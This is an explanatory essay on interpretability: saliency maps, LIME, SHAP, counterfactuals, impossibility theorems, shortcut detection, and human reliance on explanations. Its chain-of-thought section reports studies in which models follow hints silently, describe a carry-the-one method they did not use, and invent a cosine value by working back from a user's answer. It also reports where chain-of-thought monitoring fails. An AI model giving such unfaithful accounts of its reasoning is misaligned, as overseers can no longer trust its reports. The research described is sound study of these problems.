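If it happens in only one passage, the chance is 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal habits but will probably miss a single serious act. Overseers can also have another model read everything and flag anything suspicious, but then they depend on that model's judgement. For some tasks, they can skip most of the reading and check the result. A mathematician checking a proof has to read the proof, but not the days of failed attempts that came before it.

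## What does an explanation of a single decision show, and what does it leave out?

An engineer who replays a saved decision can also change part of the input. Most methods for explaining single decisions rely on such changes, whether real or calculated. These methods are much quicker than tracing a circuit, and some need no access to the weights, so a bank can use them on a model that another company runs. The explanations are called post-hoc because a separate method produces them after the decision. Many are attributions, which score each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, by its share in the output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output.

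### Gradient maps and local surrogates

Back-propagation works on the input as well as on the weights. For every pixel of a picture, it gives the rate at which the network's score for an answer, such as "bird", would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the input and S is the score. The result, displayed as an image, is a gradient map. This is one of several kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network.

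A gradient map shows the effect of very small changes and can mislead about larger ones. The saturated unit in the earlier example had a slope of only about 0.05, which suggests that its inputs hardly matter, but setting them all to zero would lower its activation from 0.98 to 0. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the real picture.

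*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that needs no gradients. Suppose a network has classified a film review as negative. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes a random selection of words from each and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the words that remain, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula may use only a few words, perhaps ten, and their coefficients are the explanation. For a picture, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

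The formula is a local surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the network near one input. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the network f, πₓ gives more weight to copies close to the input x, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates.

Ribeiro and his colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features for any decision, so they knew which features it should find. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. They also identified two weaknesses. If a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no selection of patches from the picture can explain why. If a network is strongly non-linear even near the input, no linear formula will imitate it well, although users can measure how poor the fit is.

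### Shapley values

The simplest way to score a feature's importance is to remove it and see how the output changes, but this fails when another feature is enough to produce the same output. For example, a network might approve a loan if the applicant has either a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero.

Shapley values avoid this problem. They were developed in game theory to divide a team's earnings among its members. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. In the loan example, income raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so it scores ½. The guarantor also scores ½.

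Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output over the data when only the features in S are known. A simpler version sets the unknown features to fixed baseline values. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

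Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and a missing feature must score zero. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features.

A small network that computes XOR is a difficult case for these reasonable-sounding conditions. Its output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so it outputs 0 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

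| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | +1 (output goes from 0 to 1) | −1 (output goes from 1 to 0) |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result, because both weights are ½ when there are two features:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

Switching off either x₁ or x₂ flips the output, yet both score 0, as would a third input that had no effect on the output. Integrated gradients gives the same zeros for the network that counts its inputs, because each gradient is +1 on the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and −1 on the second half.

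### What the scores lose when they add up

For on/off inputs, XOR can be written as

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

Each input adds 1 on its own, and the combination of the two subtracts 2. This −2 is an interaction, an effect of the combination and not of either input alone. An additive explanation has no term for interactions, so the Shapley calculation splits the −2 equally between the inputs. Each gets −1, which cancels the +1 it contributes alone.

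The arithmetic is correct, because the output is the same at (1, 1) as at (0, 0) and there is no gap to divide. But it is a mistake to read a score of zero as "this feature made no difference". Someone who read it that way would expect the output to stay at 0 when x₂ is switched off, but it rises to 1.

The zeros also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the average output over all four possible inputs, which is 0.5, x₁ and x₂ each score −0.25. These scores distinguish them from an irrelevant input, but don't show that changing either one alone would flip the output, or that changing both would leave it the same.

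A method can report interactions between features separately, but the list soon becomes unmanageable because thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Any short list of scores leaves out most of the possible combinations, and it is a good summary only if the network makes little use of the omitted ones near the input being explained.

### Counterfactual explanations

Another approach looks for a change that would have produced a different result, rather than dividing the credit for the actual one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain variables had been different and all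 others had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

For XOR at (1, 1), there are two equally small counterfactuals: switch off x₁, or switch off x₂. Either of them contains the fact that the Shapley scores lost. The results for the counting network are as follows:

| Method | Question it answers | Result at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | How would the output respond to a very small change in each feature? | −1 for each |
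| LIME | Which features best predict the output across altered copies of the input? | 0 for each if all four on/off combinations count equally; close to −1 if those nearest to (1, 1) dominate |
| SHAP with baseline (0, 0) | What is each feature's share of the gap between this output and the baseline output? | 0 for each |
| Counterfactual | What change would have produced a different output? | Switch off either input |

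Wachter and her colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic, so a company could provide counterfactuals without disclosing its system.

A counterfactual describes very little of the model. It doesn't show whether £50,000 would also be enough, since a network need not treat every higher income more favourably. There are usually many counterfactuals, and the smallest change may be one that the applicant can't make. A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same, which is often unrealistic, because a person who earns £15,000 more may have changed jobs. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals. They also stress that these statements describe the model and need not be true of the world. If a lender's model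 gave higher scores to people born in January, an accurate explanation might be that the applicant was born in another month, even if birth month has no effect on repayment.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

An explanation can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a saliency map that reflects that learning should change.

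Plain gradient maps changed when the weights became random, but guided back-propagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, produced almost the same picture of a bird before and after. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones. The outline of the bird was still visible, partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the original image shows through. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

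A second test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Even so, guided back-propagation highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend partly on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided back-propagation highlighted that one, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided back-propagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned, but the original experiment still shows that people can't judge a map's faithfulness by how sensible it looks.

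### What the impossibility theorems prove

SHAP and integrated gradients have a mathematical justification that many saliency maps lack, since their scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such scores can still fail to show how the output would change if a feature changed.

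The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average baseline output. Linear here means that the method scores each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature.

A model with a single input, t, shows the problem. Suppose that we want to explain its output at t = 1 with a baseline of t = 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Here are three possible models:

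| f(t) | f(0) | f(1) | Score | If t rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(2t − 1, 1 − 2t) | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |
| 2 − max(2t − 1, 1 − 2t) | 1 | 1 | 0 | output falls |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | output stays the same |

Someone who knows only that the score is 0 cannot tell which model they have. Bilodeau and his co-authors proved that this happens for every score, and for every kind of behaviour near the input. The consequence for any rule that tries to infer the behaviour from the score is

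sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate on models that have the behaviour it is meant to detect, and specificity is its lowest success rate on models that have the alternative behaviour. A coin toss gets 0.5 on each, which adds up to 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin toss.

The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about, as an all-black picture normally does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't, and attributions work well for them. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions rather than explaining black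 boxes.)

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on how well the treatment appeared to work. That may have been true, but the XOR example shows why the scores alone could not establish it.

A worst case might be rare in practice, and training might favour models for which attribution scores are informative. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh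 because it scored individual pixels, while a person looking at an attribution map usually pays attention to whole regions.

They propose changing the features and rerunning the model instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. This takes more computing than a saliency map but directly tests whether the model responds to the watermark.

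Correlated features also make it difficult to rank features by their importance to a decision. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches. Two training runs may produce networks that make identical predictions, one relying on centimetres and the other on inches. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such cases. A ranking that is faithful to each network changes between runs, one that stays the same is wrong about at least one network, and one that leaves the two features unranked relative to each other is incomplete. The proof checker Lean has verified the core proof.

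### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining networks has the same weakness, and that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For the paper's own demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, a Google language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier meant to predict a property from a network's activations,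 also had some success.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to remove. Words such as "terrible" carry sentiment before the network processes them, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. The probe can therefore find sentiment in the activations even though the network has learned nothing about it.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the real one:

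p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks. If B is 100 and none of them matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is good evidence that the finding depends on training. If ten of them match it, p is 11/101, or about 0.11, and the finding could easily be an artefact. Researchers can apply the test to an attribution by measuring how well its scores match the effects of changing the features.

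The researchers tried this on the trained BERT. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because an explanation that beats random networks can still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. The four-unit XOR network had two such explanations, and removing units could not distinguish between them. Forcing units on can reveal more. Suppose that two units, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing either one changes nothing, but forcing either one on while the input is off turns the output on, so an explanation must include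 both to predict the results. The paper recommends that researchers specify exactly which questions an explanation should answer, report how uncertain it is, and present all the explanations that fit if there is more than one. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between competing explanations.

### Finding a shortcut and testing it

Incomplete explanations can still expose serious mistakes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The 408 X-rays from COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 others came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent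 difference between the two sources as a shortcut to the right answer.

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. This drop revealed a problem but not its cause. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also arrows, the edges of the pictures, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

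To test the suggestion, the researchers swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and the networks' estimates moved in the expected directions. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, but a map only shows where a network is sensitive and leaves out what it responds to there. When the researchers moved the shoulder region to the top edge of the picture, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, which suggests that the networks were using the patient's position.

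An explanation can also help people fix a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier, not a neural network, to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right 94.0% of the time on test messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier scored only 57.3%, when guessing would have scored 50%. A version trained without many of these misleading features scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original collection, so anyone comparing test accuracy alone would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

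Interventions can also show how much a shortcut matters. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with text. An attribution method showed that CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every truck picture in their test, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The logo clearly affected some decisions, but the classifier kept most of its accuracy, which nobody could have learned from the attribution method's highlighted pictures.

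Each of these explanations suggested a specific question that an experiment could answer, such as whether the network responds to the letters on an X-ray. A counterfactual is especially easy to check, because the bank can rerun the loan application with an income of £45,000. The bank would have to repeat the check if it replaced the model before the customer applied again.

It is much harder to use a map to show that a network has no shortcuts. DeGrave and his co-authors found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays, including X-rays from new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men in all the data, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass a test on outside data. A map might then highlight ordinary parts of the chest, and a doctor would have no reason to suspect that the network was relying on sex.

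## Can a model give a true account of its own decision?

Asking a language model for its reasons seems an easier way to understand it than reading a saliency map, because anyone can ask and the model answers in ordinary sentences. Many researchers take what the model writes as evidence of how it works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveys papers on chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and finds that about a quarter treat this text as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 do.

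A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have contributed to that answer, because the forward passes that produced the answer were already over. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes its own earlier tokens as input for each later one. The text can therefore be part of the calculation, though it need not be.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced the answer with an attribution graph. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

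When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. That method does give 95, so nobody could have caught the error in the model's explanation by checking the arithmetic.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing them. Nothing in that training would make the explanation match the method. The graph covers only part of the computation, so the model could have carried digits in the part that nobody traced. But in a related example, the researchers tested the last-digit route by replacing the feature for "6 + 9" with one for "9 + 9". The last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, as it should if the model was using that route.

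### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought might be more reliable, since it comes before the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to that option, the hint had probably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this:

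faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that the hint changed)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to size. They also depended on the kind of hint:

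| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

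In this study DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company serving the model may have updated it, but much of the difference could come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applies three methods of deciding this to the same 10,276 chains of thought. For the professor hint, a method that began with a keyword search counted 97.3% of the chains as acknowledgements. Another method, which used an AI model to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted only 53.9%. A chain that mentions the professor but contains other reasons for choosing the same option can count as an acknowledgement under the first method but not the second. The percentages are therefore a poor basis for ranking models across studies, although both methods found chains that did not acknowledge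 the hint.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt included an instruction to select exactly one answer but none to say where it came from.

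Newer models still follow hints without saying so. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on questions that each model could often answer correctly without a hint. They measured how often a model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

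Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out does not make an account false. A short text can't include everything that happens in a network, and in some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They are right that a chain can describe real steps and still omit the hint. But an incomplete account can mislead as much as a false one if the reader wants to know whether the professor's opinion affected the answer.

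The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a model's written reasoning could omit a hint that influenced its answer. The hint may bias the reasoning at many points instead of fixing the answer at the start, and the model may not mention the hint if doing so doesn't help it reach an answer.

Sometimes, however, the chain of reasoning includes a step that the model never performed. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine.

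### When the model needs the text

Written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't reach the answer without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives an architectural reason. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

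In one of Dhoot and Hao's hints, the model has to start with 3 and do the following three times: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. This gives 70, then 5, then 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C if A is 0. In their main experiment, which used a simpler calculation of this kind, the rate of silent hint-following was at most 5 percentage points above the baseline. That result alone is ambiguous, because a model may ignore a hint that it can't easily decode. But when the models did follow these hints, they usually wrote out the steps.

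METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a larger test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The researchers chose mathematics problems that the models had failed in all of ten attempts, and asked for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer, which made guessing impractical. They then supplied clues to the answers, so a model that got a problem right had almost certainly used the clue. The researchers collected 21,272 runs with clues that were too complicated for the models to work out without a chain of thought. A model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue in only three of those runs.

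This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's, because a chain of thought can pass without mentioning the clue if it shows the working. By the stricter standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues. METR argues that the lenient standard is enough for most safety work. Another model, given the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

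Measurements inside networks also suggest that a question's difficulty affects how early a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could do this long before a reader of the text could, so the model wrote much of the text after its answer was settled. On hard science questions, the probes' predictions changed as the reasoning went on. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts.

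Which tasks are hard depends on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can multiply multi-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but most of the other models Dhoot and Hao tested cannot. As models improve, they may need to write out the steps for fewer tasks.

Even when a model does need the text, something can influence the answer without appearing in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models descriptions of patients with ten possible thyroid conditions. They removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and calculated

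R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact in the description and p₀ is the share without it. If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, R is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. At least a fifth of its correct diagnoses then depended on the sex, assuming that the model can't do better without this information than it does when the information is missing. An honest chain of thought would mention the influence at least that often.

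The researchers counted only patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a note that it was uncertain whether the patient took thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never included either as a reason.

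They then took chains that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, stopped each one where the answer first settled, and added the sex to the patient's description without changing the chain. Adding it had only about 7% of the usual effect. Most of the influence must therefore have come while the model was writing the chain, which fits the idea of nudged reasoning.

These results are compatible with METR's. A model needs extra steps to use a complicated clue, and it may have to write them down. A patient's sex is a single fact that can influence many other steps without needing any of its own. Written reasoning may therefore reveal elaborate plans well but simple biases poorly. However, Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless influences, in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

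### Can a model detect changes inside itself?

Researchers can also ask a model about its internal state and compare the answer with that state. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by injecting concepts into Anthropic's models. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

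A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and named the concept before using the word elsewhere in its answer. Otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

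When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He warns that the model may invent its descriptions of how an injection feels even when it names the concept correctly.

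A model's answer may also understate what is going on inside it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters nearly always answered "no" to such a question, although the network contained a signal of the injection. Changing the prompt greatly improved its reports.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task easier to score. They marked ten places in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model where they had injected it. The text stayed the same, so the model could not find the answer by reading it. Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time.

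| Model | Named the right place | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |

These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Their main contribution is to show how the model produces its report. They found two groups of attention heads, the separate parts of a layer's attention mechanism. One group affects whether the model reports a change at all, and the other affects which place it names. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group was still supplying the location.

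Zou and colleagues cite critics who think models may only be detecting that something is abnormal, without any richer awareness of their own states. For explaining decisions, it matters more that noticing a foreign pattern is much simpler than identifying which of thousands of ordinary activations led to an answer. No experiment has shown that a model can do the second reliably.

### People also give reasons that were not the causes

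Psychologists found similar errors in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality, and none mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

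Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as its participants. They concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead rely on shared ideas about what usually causes it. Anthropic gives a similar account of the addition example, in which the model described the usual way to add.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Some justified their choice by citing details, such as earrings, that the face they had first chosen did not have. The researchers called this choice blindness and later reproduced it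 in a supermarket with jam and tea.

Neither experiment shows that people lack insight into their decisions. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that shoppers may have compared the stockings from left to right and favoured the most recent pair, so that position affected their choice only indirectly. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but first helped some people to recall in detail how they had chosen. These people detected about 80% of the swaps. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while they work on a problem than when they later explain what caused their behaviour. Language models show a loosely similar pattern, since a chain of thought that a model needs to reach its answer is usually more informative than a justification it gives afterwards.

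The comparison supports the conclusion that a fluent, confident explanation can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. It doesn't show that people and models make these errors through the same mechanism, or settle whether it is fair to expect more from a machine than from a person.

A network's explanation of its decision can be checked more directly than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which individuals it influenced. With a network, researchers can replay a single decision and change one part of it.

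Lindsey used this advantage in an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. Johansson and his colleagues could swap a photograph but could not implant a preference for the new one.

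Most users of a chatbot cannot see its activations, but they can ask the same question in a new conversation without the professor's opinion and check whether the answer changes. They may have to do this several times because answers vary between attempts.

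## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

A chatbot user can test an explanation by asking the question again in a different way, but most people just read the explanation and decide whether to accept the answer. They may accept a wrong answer, which is called over-reliance, or reject a right one, which is called under-reliance. A useful explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has increased their trust without improving their judgement.

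### The flat with three bathrooms

If a model is simple enough, people can look at the model itself and don't need a post-hoc explanation that might be unfaithful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing the model helps, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. All groups saw the same flats and, for ordinary flats, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

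In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The researchers had also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes the prediction much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

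Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting the mistake than those who didn't. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well this group corrected the mistake, but it still made people without the warning worse at correcting it.

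The participants were lay people using one linear model for a short time, so the results may not apply to experts or to more complicated models. The formula was also very useful to the researchers, who could see that it put too much weight on bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom flat to exploit this.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Several earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their score.

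Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right a fraction a of the time. If an explanation raises people's rate of agreement by d, equally for right and wrong answers, their accuracy changes by

a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)d

If an AI's advice on yes-or-no decisions is right 87% of the time, and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, although they are no better at recognising mistakes. If the advice is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that used only correct advice, so it can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

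Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

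On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words supporting that answer scored 88%. No type of explanation was significantly better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

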